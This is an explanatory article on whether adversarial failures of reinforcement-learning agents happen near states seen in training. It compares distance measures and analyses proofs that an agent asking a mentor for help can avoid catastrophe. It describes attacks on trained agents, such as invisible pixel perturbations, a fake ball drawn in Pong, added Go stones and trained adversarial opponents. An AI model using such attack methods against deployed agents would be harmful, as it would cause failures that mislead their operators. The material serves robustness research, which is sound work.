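# Do adversarial failures of reinforcement-learning agents occur in states close to familiar ones?

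## What makes a state close to a familiar one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes and returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Such agents play Go and many Atari video games better than people do, and they control simulated robots. Researchers have also found several ways to make them fail, sometimes so badly that an agent with an excellent average record loses nearly every point.

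It is less clear whether these failures happen in situations close to those the agent met in training or in situations that were new to it. The answer affects how to repair an agent, because practice on one lost position helps with the next only if the two have enough in common. It also matters for a family of mathematical proofs that an agent can avoid catastrophe, because they assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Both the repairs and the proofs depend on what "close" means, and researchers measure closeness in several ways that disagree with one another, sometimes completely.

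### Agents, states and observations

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, which gives a probability for each available action in every state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's weights. The goal is a high total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually a little below 1.

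In this model the agent reads the state directly, but in practice it receives an observation, which can omit parts of the state. The standard example is *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). Its preprocessing turns each colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels into a grey one of 84 × 84, and the network receives the last four frames as a stack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the frames are stacked because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Four frames also show its velocity, but anything that left the screen before them stays hidden.

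An attacker has three main ways to make a trained agent, the victim, fail while the victim's policy stays fixed. The attacker can change the victim's observations without changing the true state of the environment, which is called an observation perturbation. The attacker can also edit the state itself, for example by adding two stones to a Go board, so that the victim faces a slightly different real position. If the victim shares its environment with another player, the attacker can train that player to make this particular victim fail using only legal actions. The trained player's policy is called an adversarial policy.

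In *Beyond L_∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) write a perturbed observation as ν(s). The victim chooses its action as if the state were ν(s), but the environment moves on from the true state s. One can therefore ask separately how far ν(s) and s each lie from anything the victim has observed before. The true state may be familiar at the first step of an attack but unfamiliar after twenty misled actions. An adversarial opponent doesn't alter the victim's observations, so anything unfamiliar in them must come from the actual state of the game.

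### Which states count as familiar?

The basic tool for saying how often an agent meets a state is the discounted state-visitation distribution, which some authors call the occupancy distribution. Chen and colleagues define it as

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the environment is in state s at step t when play starts in the usual way and the agent follows its policy π. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so d is a probability distribution (a density if states vary continuously). Equivalently, if you watch the agent and stop at each step with probability 1 − γ, d(s) is the probability that you stop in state s.

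The discounting gives little weight to states that occur late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry about 63% of the weight, and all the steps from 500 onward together carry less than 1%. A state that occurs near the end of every long game can therefore have a tiny d(s), even though the agent has been there thousands of times. A plain count of visits may be a better measure of familiarity than the discounted version, which comes from the mathematics of maximising reward.

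An agent doesn't train with a single policy. It starts by acting almost at random and changes with every update, and each version visits different states. If one draws a policy πᵢ with probability αᵢ and then follows it, the resulting state distribution is Σ αᵢ dᵢ(s), where dᵢ is the visitation distribution of πᵢ (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018, *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*). A training run is roughly such a mixture, where αᵢ is the share of experience that version i of the agent collected.

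In games, the training distribution also depends on the opponents, since both players affect which states occur. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play in pairs, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Their training distribution therefore combines states from a great many pairings of different versions of the two players. It covers clumsy beginners as well as experts, but it is still narrow in one respect, because all of the opponents came out of the same kind of training.

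A familiar state is one that the agent visited during training, or one with appreciable probability under the training mixture. A state is near-familiar if it is a small distance from a familiar state under some stated measure, and novel if it is far from all familiar states. A state is out-of-distribution if it has very low probability under the distribution that produced the training data. A rare state can therefore be both out-of-distribution and near-familiar if it differs only a little from common ones.

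States that an agent visited only early in training may no longer matter much. A DQN learns from a replay buffer of recent transitions, so a state that only the early, unskilled versions of the agent reached is no longer in the buffer late in training, even though it is in the training record. Familiar states may also differ between two agents trained on the same game with the same algorithm, because, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, even the network's random initial weights affect which states the agent encounters in training.

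Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state valid if at least one policy reaches it with positive probability from the normal start. Every state the agent visited in training is valid, but a valid state can also be entirely new to the agent. Invalid states are inputs that the network would accept but the environment can never produce, such as a screen of random static. An input can therefore be strange because it comes from an unvisited part of the game or because the game cannot produce it, and different measures of distance detect these two kinds of strangeness.

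### Measuring the distance between two states

The most common measures of closeness are norms of the difference between two inputs, treated as lists of numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack with an L∞ limit of ε may change every number by up to ε.

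An Atari screen can look the same to a person as a familiar one and still be a picture that the game never draws. A stack of four frames has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values, which agents usually receive on a scale from 0 to 1. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) divides each grey value by 255 to get this scale, so neighbouring shades of grey are 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart. Suppose an attacker shifts every value by 0.005, some up and some down. The L2 distance from the original is √(28,224 × 0.005²) = 168 × 0.005 = 0.84. No person would notice the change, but a shift of 0.005 is 1.275 shades, so every pixel lands between two shades that the screen can show.

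Now take the original stack again and, in the newest frame only, move a white ball of 4 × 4 pixels to another place on a black background. Sixteen pixels go from 1 to 0 and sixteen others from 0 to 1, which gives an L2 distance of √32 ≈ 5.66, nearly seven times as far. But a ball in a different place is one of the most ordinary things in the game. (The new place has to be one that the ball could have reached from where the other three frames show it, or the stack as a whole becomes impossible even though each frame is normal.)

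| Measure | Every pixel shifted by 0.005 | Ball moved in the newest frame | Which is nearer to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm | 0.005 | 1 | Shifted pixels |
| L2 norm | 0.84 | 5.66 | Shifted pixels |
| L1 norm | 141 | 32 | Moved ball |
| Number of pixels changed | 28,224 | 32 | Moved ball |

Which of two states is closer to a familiar one depends on the norm used to measure distance, and limiting a different norm produces a different attack. Huang and colleagues tested attacks under L∞ and L1 limits on an agent that played Pong. Under an L∞ limit, their method spread an invisible change over the whole picture, and rounding the changed picture to the 256 shades of an ordinary image file restored the original exactly. Under an L1 limit, the best attack drew a fake ball lower than the real one. In their scheme, an L∞ limit of 0.001 corresponds to an L1 limit of 0.001 × 28,224, enough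 to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

Another weakness of norms is that they treat all the numbers in a state alike, even when those numbers measure different things. Chen and colleagues took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of eleven numbers for height, angles and velocities, and added a constant 0.4 to one number at a time in the policy's observations. Without interference, the robot earned a total reward of 3,548, averaged over 20 episodes. With the error on its torso's angle, it earned 3,584, so the error did no harm. With the same error on the torso's angular velocity, it earned 415. Every altered observation was exactly 0.4 from the true one under L∞, L1 and L2, because only one number changed. Chen and colleagues also note that a robot about to fall is more sensitive to a given error than a stable one.

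Their remedy is to give each coordinate i in each state s its own limit rᵢ(s), and to make these limits as large as possible while keeping the policy's expected loss within a chosen tolerance. This is a sensible way to test a policy, but it can't help us decide where failures happen. If "close" means "within the changes that the policy tolerates", then by definition no large failure can be close to a familiar state.

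### Counting edits and asking a stronger player

Go positions are discrete, so the natural distance between two of them is the number of stones by which they differ. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for failures in positions with one or two added stones. The number of stones alone would have been a poor guide, because one well-placed stone can save or kill a large group. This changes the correct move, so an agent that plays differently has not made a mistake.

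They therefore added a second requirement, which they checked with a strong Go program called the examiner. The examiner simulates 800 continuations and estimates the probability V(s) that the player to move will win from position s. An edited position s′ counts as equivalent to s if the same player is to move and |V(s) − V(s′)| is below a small threshold. If the edit adds one black and one white stone, each must be "meaningless" by itself, meaning that placing it changes the estimated chance of winning no more than passing would. This rules out pairs of important moves whose effects cancel.

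The examiner is also a neural network with search, so it can blunder on the edited board for the same reasons as the victim. Lan and colleagues reduce this risk, but don't eliminate it, by making the examiner also consider the move it rated best on the original board. The examiner then keeps whichever of the two estimates is better for the player to move.

Equal value has another limitation, because a probability of winning is a single number and thousands of unrelated positions share the value 0.5. By that criterion alone, an opening and an endgame could be at distance zero, so it works only in combination with the count of stones. Even together, the two criteria establish only that s′ is close to s. To call s′ near-familiar, we also need to know that s was familiar from training.

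Some papers deliberately leave the choice of measure open. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), which studies edits to an agent's surroundings, limits those edits by a "semantic" distance that the experimenter specifies for each domain. Results from two domains are therefore not on a common scale.

### Comparing a state with everything the agent has visited

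The measures so far compare a state with one particular original. Judging familiarity requires comparing the state with all of training, most directly by measuring its distance to the nearest visited state. Sun and colleagues use a similar measure, but with valid states instead of visited ones. They call a state realistic if its L2 distance to the nearest valid state is below a threshold, and they say that an altered observation has changed its meaning if the nearest valid state is no longer the true one.

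In the Atari example, this sorts the two pictures as a player would. The stack with shifted pixels lies 0.84 from the nearest picture the game can draw, which is the original, so its meaning is unchanged. The stack with the moved ball lies at distance zero because the game can draw it, and its meaning is different. Sun and colleagues argue that most norm-limited attacks leave the meaning unchanged. In their driving simulator, noise of up to 15 shades per pixel was plainly visible but did not move the pedestrians in the picture.

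The measure has the faults of whatever norm it uses, and it also ignores how often the agent visited a state in training. A state visited once, by accident, in a billion steps counts as much as one visited in every game. The measure is also hard to compute, because nobody has a list of all valid states. Sun and colleagues instead estimate the distance from the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal frames, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how good that network is.

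By contrast, a state's density, meaning its probability under the visitation distribution, fully accounts for frequency but ignores distance. Raw counts are of little use for this in Go, because the game has so many positions that almost any board from the middle of a new game, routine or bizarre, has a count of zero in the training record. A useful estimate has to spread some probability from each visited position to its neighbours, which requires deciding which positions are neighbours.

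*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a further problem with continuous inputs, which is that density depends on the coordinates. Changing coordinates lowers the density where it stretches the space and raises it where it squeezes the space, although the underlying events are the same. For example, suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no value is more typical than another, and we record z = x² instead. The density of z is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. The first point now looks nine times as typical as the second, though only the notation has changed. This problem would remain even if the density were estimated without error. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can make the density completely flat or give every point any chosen score.

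In a high-dimensional standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples fall near a sphere of radius √D around it, where D is the number of independent coordinates. For an input as large as the Atari stack, the radius would be √28,224 = 168, and samples would almost never fall near the point of highest density. Some researchers therefore test for typicality by checking whether a state's log-density is close to the average log-density. Le Lan and Dinh show that the result of this test also depends on the coordinates. They conclude that density can be used to judge something "abnormal" only when combined with explicit prior knowledge about what makes things alike.

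### Measuring distance inside a neural network

One way to judge whether two states are close is to use a neural network that has already learned which differences matter. The values the network computes internally for an input, called its activations, form a long vector. One can measure the distance between two states' vectors instead of between their pixels. A vector used this way is called an embedding.

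*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) uses a measure called LPIPS to compare how an altered screen looks with the original. LPIPS feeds both pictures to a network trained on images, rescales the activations at several layers, and adds up the squared differences with fixed weights. Earlier work had found that the result agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, an attack that searches for the smallest harmful change in norm brought the agent down to −20.8, and slightly blurring the screen brought it down to −21.0. The LPIPS distance from the original screen was 0.61 for the attack, about seventeen times the 0.035 for the blur, even though the blur required no knowledge of the agent.

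Perceptual distance does not measure how much a difference matters in a game, however. The ball in Pong covers only sixteen pixels, but almost everything in the game depends on it, and there is no reason to expect a network trained for other purposes to give it extra weight.

Closeness can also be measured with the victim's own network, which learned on the game in question. Gleave and colleagues fitted a density to a victim's activations against a normal opponent, and used it to score the activations that other opponents caused. This score measures how unusual a situation is for the victim's internal processing, but it can make different states look alike and similar states look different. If the network discards some feature of the situation, two very different states can produce the same activations. And in a network without memory, an attack that changes the victim's action must change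 its activations somewhere, since identical activations would give an identical output. Unusual activations could therefore come from a truly new state or from a familiar one with a small alteration that the network amplified.

### From single states to whole distributions

An attack usually changes what the victim encounters over entire games, not just in one frame, so it may be better to compare the distribution of states under attack with the distribution in training. Two common measures are total variation distance and Wasserstein distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

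*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives an example with two distributions, one with all of its probability on the point 0 and the other with all of it on the point 10. The Wasserstein distance between them is 10, and it would be 1 if the second point were 1. Total variation is 1 in both cases because the distributions do not overlap. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) explains that total variation is what Wasserstein distance becomes when any two different points count as one unit apart, however far apart they actually are.

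Two standard measures of the distance between distributions give very different results for the Atari noise. Suppose an attacker shifts the pixels of every frame by 0.005, so that the victim receives only stacks that the game cannot draw. The total variation distance between the training stacks and the attacked ones is then 1, the maximum, because the game can draw every stack in the first group and none in the second. The Wasserstein distance, with L2 as the distance between stacks, is at most 0.84, because each noisy stack is only 0.84 from its original. For comparison, an all-black stack and an all-white one are 168 apart.

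Total variation and Wasserstein distance can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) considers a distribution that sits at 0 with probability 1 − 1/n and at the point n with probability 1/n. As n grows, its total variation distance from a distribution that always sits at 0 shrinks towards zero, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1 because the probability that must be moved shrinks at the same rate as the distance it must move grows. The same can happen in an Atari game if an opponent can steer play onto a bonus screen with a bright background 1% of the time and leave it otherwise unchanged. If every pixel on that screen differs by at least 0.6 from every familiar screen, total variation is only 0.01, but each bonus stack is at least 168 × 0.6 ≈ 101 from anything familiar. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least 1.01, more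 than for the noise. The choice of distance determines which attack counts as taking the victim farther from familiar states.

These figures describe what the victim observes. The true states also shift, because misled actions lead to different places. Chen and colleagues bound this shift by assuming that a small change in the observation changes the policy's choice of action by at most L_π times as much, and that a small change in the action changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L_P times as much. If no coordinate of the observation moves by more than r, the total variation distance between the visitation distributions with and without the attack is at most γ L_P L_π r / (2(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99 this is 49.5 times the product L_P L_π r. Once the product passes about 0.02, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because total variation distance can never exceed 1. A perturbation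 that is tiny at each step may therefore leave the agent in familiar states or lead it to entirely different ones. Chen and colleagues add that the assumption about next-state probabilities often fails for simulated robots, because a foot either touches the ground or does not.

The claim that an agent failed "close to" its training is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the distance measure and whether it applies to the observation or to the true state. The safety proofs also leave this measure unspecified. They rely on local generalization, the assumption that using the action of a supervisor, called the mentor, from a similar input results in a loss of at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Anyone applying such a proof to a real agent must supply the distance measure.

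## What do guarantees against catastrophe assume about nearby states?

A reinforcement-learning agent normally learns that an action is bad by taking it. This works in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is losing and starting again, but not for a surgical robot or a car, where a mistake can be fatal and good performance afterwards can't make up for it. An untried action might be the best one available or it might be catastrophic, and an agent that learns only by trial and error can't tell which without taking it.

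Learning theorists usually rule out catastrophe by assuming that no action has irreversible effects, or that someone regularly resets the agent to its starting point. They then measure success by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward a good policy would have received, and require the average regret per round to approach zero. An agent can meet that standard while making any number of terrible mistakes, as long as their share of all rounds approaches zero.

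*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring the total risk the agent adds, not the average, to approach zero. The paper proves that an agent can meet this standard if it can ask a mentor for help and local generalization holds.

### A model in which any round can be the last

In the model, the agent acts for T rounds. In round t, it sees an input xₜ, a list of n numbers, and either picks an action yₜ itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take and takes that action. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs.

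The chance of surviving every round is the product of the per-round survival probabilities, so it can be tiny even when the average loss per round is small. An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 loses only 0.001 per round on average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

If πᵐ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

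with both products running over all T rounds. This is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, on the same inputs. The aim is for R to approach zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T, so that the agent needs help in a shrinking share of rounds. It may seem odd that a total could shrink as the number of rounds grows. It can because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful from the start when T is larger.

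The agent never observes the payoffs, just as someone can see whether a car crashed but not that a certain manoeuvre had a 2% chance of causing a crash. All of the agent's information comes from the mentor's answers. The guarantee doesn't require a perfect mentor, but an agent with zero regret is exactly as likely to cause a catastrophe as the mentor would have been. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better not to build that application.

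### Local generalization, term by term

An agent that rarely asks has to apply the answers it got to inputs it did not ask about. Local generalization is the assumption that lets it do so. For some constant L > 0 and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The subscript t is left out because the inequality has to hold for the payoff function of every round. Here x is the agent's current situation and x′ is another one, such as a situation it asked about earlier. μ(x, πᵐ(x)) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x if the agent does what the mentor would do in x. μ(x, πᵐ(x′)) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, still in x, if the agent does what the mentor would do in x′. The right side is L times the Euclidean (L2) distance between x and x′. If L = 0.5 and the distance is 0.1, using the mentor's action from x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most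 0.05.

The inequality restricts only pairs of situations in which the mentor would act differently, because the left side is zero when the action is the same. If the mentor's action in x is perfectly safe, and the action the mentor would take in x′ is certain to be fatal in x, then the left side is 1 and x and x′ must be at least 1/L apart. Close to any border where the mentor switches from one action to another, both actions must therefore be nearly equally safe.

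The inequality involves only the payoffs μ, which describe how dangerous each action really is, and πᵐ, which describes what the mentor does. It places no condition on the learner's neural network, so an attack that makes a trained network switch actions by changing a few pixels does not by itself contradict the assumption.

A more common assumption in mathematics is Lipschitz continuity, which here means that the payoff of any fixed action changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ between x and x′. If the mentor always takes the safest action, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization with the constant 2L. Write D for ‖x − x′‖. Moving from x to x′ changes the payoff of the action πᵐ(x′) by at most LD, so

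μ(x, πᵐ(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, πᵐ(x′)) − LD.

The mentor's action in x′ is the best one there, so it is at least as safe in x′ as πᵐ(x) is. Moving back to x costs at most another LD:

μ(x′, πᵐ(x′)) − LD ≥ μ(x′, πᵐ(x)) − LD ≥ μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − 2LD.

This argument fails with a worse mentor, because the mentor might switch between a safe and a dangerous action for no reason, even if the payoffs vary smoothly. Local generalization then has to be a separate assumption.

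The inputs x can be any numerical encoding of the agent's situation. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption might fail for an encoding that simply records the size. The paper argues that the two spots would then not really be similar, and that a better encoding would place them far apart.

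This defence applies almost too widely, because any encoding can be made to satisfy local generalization. Adding one number to the encoding, equal to 0 where the mentor would take one action and 1 where the mentor would take the other, puts situations that call for different actions at least 1 apart. Local generalization then holds with L = 1, whatever the payoffs are. But nobody can compute that number without already knowing what the mentor would do. The existence of a suitable encoding is therefore a weak requirement, and most of the difficulty lies in the proof's other requirement, that the agent can measure distances in that encoding. Plaut and colleagues stress that the agent need not know the encoding or L, only the distance to the nearest relevant input it has asked about.

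### An agent that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The agent starts with a class of policies known to include the mentor's. If the class is infinite, the algorithm replaces it with a finite list of policies that approximates it. The algorithm then combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a test for unfamiliar inputs.

Hedge starts by giving every policy on the list the same weight. In each round, with a small probability p, the agent asks the mentor as a random check, and Hedge reduces the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, Hedge draws a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and that policy proposes an action. Policies that often disagree with the mentor soon have almost no influence.

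Before taking the proposed action, the agent checks its record of inputs that it found unfamiliar and asked the mentor about. If the mentor chose the same action for at least one input within a distance of ε^(1/n) of the current one, where ε is a small number set in advance, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the input and the answer to its record.

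It is essential that the agent compares the current input only with inputs where the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and the record contains an input 0.01 away where the mentor turned left and another 0.3 away where the mentor turned right. The agent turns left if Hedge proposes it, but asks the mentor if Hedge proposes turning right, even though the record contains a nearly identical input. An input is therefore familiar or unfamiliar only relative to a proposed action. An ordinary novelty detector would allow the right turn because it uses only the input.

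The rule puts a limit on how much harm an unassisted mistake can do. Suppose that the agent takes action y in situation x without asking. Then the record contains an input x′ with πᵐ(x′) = y and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε^(1/n). Because y is the mentor's action for x′, local generalization applies directly:

μ(x, y) = μ(x, πᵐ(x′)) ≥ μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − Lε^(1/n).

So even if the mentor would have done something else, the mistake reduces the chance of survival in that round by at most Lε^(1/n).

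To get from one round to the whole game, Plaut and colleagues use a simple fact about products of numbers between 0 and 1. For two rounds in which the mentor's payoffs are a₁ and a₂ and the agent's slightly lower payoffs are b₁ and b₂,

a₁a₂ − b₁b₂ = (a₁ − b₁)a₂ + b₁(a₂ − b₂) ≤ (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂).

For any number of rounds, the difference between the products is at most the sum of the differences in the individual rounds. A round adds nothing to this sum if the agent does what the mentor would do. If Hedge's proposal differs from the mentor's action in M rounds, the regret is at most M × Lε^(1/n).

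The remaining step is to limit M. With random checks at rate p, Hedge is expected to make at most 2 log(N)/p² more mistakes than the best policy on a list of N policies. The algorithm sets p = 1/√(εT), so this bound becomes 2εT log(N). A smaller ε makes mistakes rarer and less harmful, but the agent has to ask more often.

### Why cheap mistakes can still add up to catastrophe

Theorem 4.1 of Plaut and colleagues shows that local generalization is not enough without also restricting the mentor's policy to a known, manageable class. If local generalization is the only assumption, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 for any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, which means that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

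The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short, equal sections and flips a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action always has payoff 1. The wrong action has payoff 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer about one section gives no information about any other.

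With f sections, a wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that round by at most L/(2f). If f were equal to T, even an agent that was wrong in every round would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. If f were smaller than the number of questions, the agent could ask about every section. The proof therefore uses a value of f between the number of questions and T, roughly the square root of their product.

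Suppose that T is a billion, L = 1, and the agent asks 100,000 questions. The construction then has f = 10 million sections, and at least 99% of them never contain a question. If inputs are spread evenly, the agent picks the wrong action in about half of all rounds. Each wrong action adds 1/(4f) to the risk of catastrophe on average, or one in 40 million, and never more than one in 20 million. Over the whole run, the risks from half a billion mistakes sum to 12.5, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

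These failures occur close to familiar inputs. If the agent spaces its 100,000 questions evenly, every input it meets lies within 0.000005 of one for which it knows the right action. Local generalization holds throughout and limits the damage from each mistake, but it can't limit the number of mistakes.

### What the mentor's policy has to be like

The positive result, Theorem 5.2, bounds the number of mistakes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is not too complex. Its two versions measure complexity differently.

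One guarantee uses the Littlestone dimension, which is defined by a game. An opponent chooses inputs one by one, and a learner tries to predict the right action for each before being told the answer. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best possible learner, when some policy in the class is right every time. If this number is finite, the guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an attacker who reacts to everything the agent does.

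The other uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. This requirement is easier to meet. One example is the class of policies that choose one action below some cut-off between 0 and 1 and the other action above it. Its VC dimension is only 1, because for two different inputs no such policy can choose the upper action for the smaller input and the lower action for the larger one. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always present an input from the middle of the range where the cut-off might still be and declare the learner's guess wrong.

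When they assume only finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues also need the inputs to be "smooth": the opponent chooses a probability distribution for each input instead of the exact input, and no region can have a probability of more than 1/σ times its share of the space. If σ = 0.01, a region that makes up a millionth of the space can have a probability of at most one in ten thousand. An attacker who can set every pixel exactly violates this condition. Ordinary Atari screens also violate it if the comparison is with a uniform distribution over continuous pixel values, because the 256 shades a screen can show take up no volume in that space. The condition can be stated relative to another fixed distribution, but the actual inputs must still not be too concentrated relative to that distribution.

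Under either version, with d as the relevant dimension and ε set to T^(−2n/(2n+1)), the theorem gives an expected regret of order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

and the number of questions grows more slowly than T. (In the Littlestone version, σ plays no role.) The main factor comes from multiplying the number of mistakes by the cost of each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the mistakes number εT = T^(1/(2n+1)) and each costs at most ε^(1/n) = T^(−2/(2n+1)). For n = 2 and a billion rounds, that is about 63 mistakes with a cost of 0.00025 each, for a total of 0.016. Over longer horizons the agent makes more mistakes, but their cost falls faster than their number rises.

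Local generalization can also make a hard learning problem easier. For the cut-off policies, Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that works even when an opponent chooses every input exactly. It divides the line into short intervals, makes one query in each, and splits an interval in half when too many inputs fall into it. An opponent can still force endless mistakes near the cut-off, but these do little harm. With L = 1 and a billion inputs between 0 and 1, one setting of the algorithm makes at most 28 million queries and has a regret of at most 0.00013.

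An appendix gives an example of how the guarantee can fail without local generalization. Suppose that any action other than the mentor's is immediately fatal, and that the mentor takes a special action in just one of 10 million sections and the ordinary action everywhere else. This class of policies is simple, with finite VC dimension, and the inputs can be uniform. An agent that can ask the mentor 100,000 questions has at most a 1% chance of finding the special section. Over a billion rounds, about 100 inputs will fall into that section, and the agent has to get every one of them right. Here too the regret approaches 1 as T grows. Some assumption has to limit the harm a mistake can do, although Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a different one, perhaps based on Bayesian inference, could replace local generalization.

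### The number of dimensions

The exponent −1/(2n+1) approaches zero as n grows, so the guarantee weakens quickly when an input consists of many numbers. The table gives the main factor in the regret for a billion rounds and two settings the algorithm uses. The rows for 11 and 28,224 correspond to Hopper's state and the Atari stack.

| Dimension n | Regret factor T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Distance threshold ε^(1/n) | Share of rounds with a random check |
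|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.00025 | 12.6% |
| 11 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 28,224 | 0.9996 | 0.9993 | 99.98% |

Regret cannot exceed 1, so a bound with a factor of 0.9996 is almost meaningless. The factor falls to one half only when T reaches 2^(2n+1), which is 32 rounds for n = 2, about 8 million for n = 11, and a number with almost 17,000 digits for the Atari stack. The random checks alone would also make the agent ask the mentor in nearly every round.

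If every possible input must lie within a set distance of a recorded one, halving that distance multiplies the number of recorded inputs needed by about 2ⁿ, where n is the number of input dimensions. That factor is 4 in two dimensions and 2,048 in eleven.

At the Atari threshold of 0.9993, the test would also sort screens unhelpfully. It would count the stack with shifted pixels, 0.84 from its original, as familiar, but not the one with the moved ball, 5.66 away. If moving the ball that far could make the mentor's earlier action fatal, L would have to be at least 1/5.66, or about 0.18. The proof would then allow a single mistake to add about 18 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

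Even the figure for two dimensions understates the bound, because it leaves out constants and logarithms. Substituting the chosen ε into the paper's general bound gives two logarithmic factors, although the theorem states only one. This makes no difference in the limit, but for a billion rounds the two factors multiply 0.016 by about 340. If all the remaining constants were 1, the bound would drop below 1 only at around 10^15 rounds.

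Computation is also an obstacle, because the list of policies that Hedge uses can contain up to (41/ε)^d entries. With n = 2, d = 10 and a billion rounds, that limit is about 10^88. The theorem shows that safe learning with occasional help is possible in principle, and it was not meant as a practical method for playing Atari games. An encoding with only a few dimensions would make the list far shorter, but it would still have to satisfy local generalization, and the agent would still have to measure distances in it correctly.

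### Actions that change what comes next

In the model so far, regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. In a Markov decision process, actions affect which states occur later, so the agent and the mentor may reach quite different states. The 2025 follow-up extends the method to this case, with no resets and states the agent may never be able to leave.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the starting state indicates which is which. If we judged an agent only on the states it reaches, an agent in Hell would count as a success, because no action available there does better. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each follow its own trajectory, and compare their total rewards. By this measure, an agent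 that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state. The assumption is that the total variation distance between P(s, πᵐ(s)) and P(s, πᵐ(s′)) is at most L‖s − s′‖, where P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. Using the mentor's action from a nearby state therefore has only a small probability of changing where the agent goes next. The main theorem doesn't require the rewards to satisfy any such condition.

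In the proof, the catastrophe is leaving the mentor's path, which means ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Each unassisted mistake adds a small probability of this, and the earlier argument shows that the sum of these probabilities is low. Once the agent has left the path, it can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step, or T in total. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total probability of leaving, plus a smaller term for mistakes in the rewards along the way. Apart from logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

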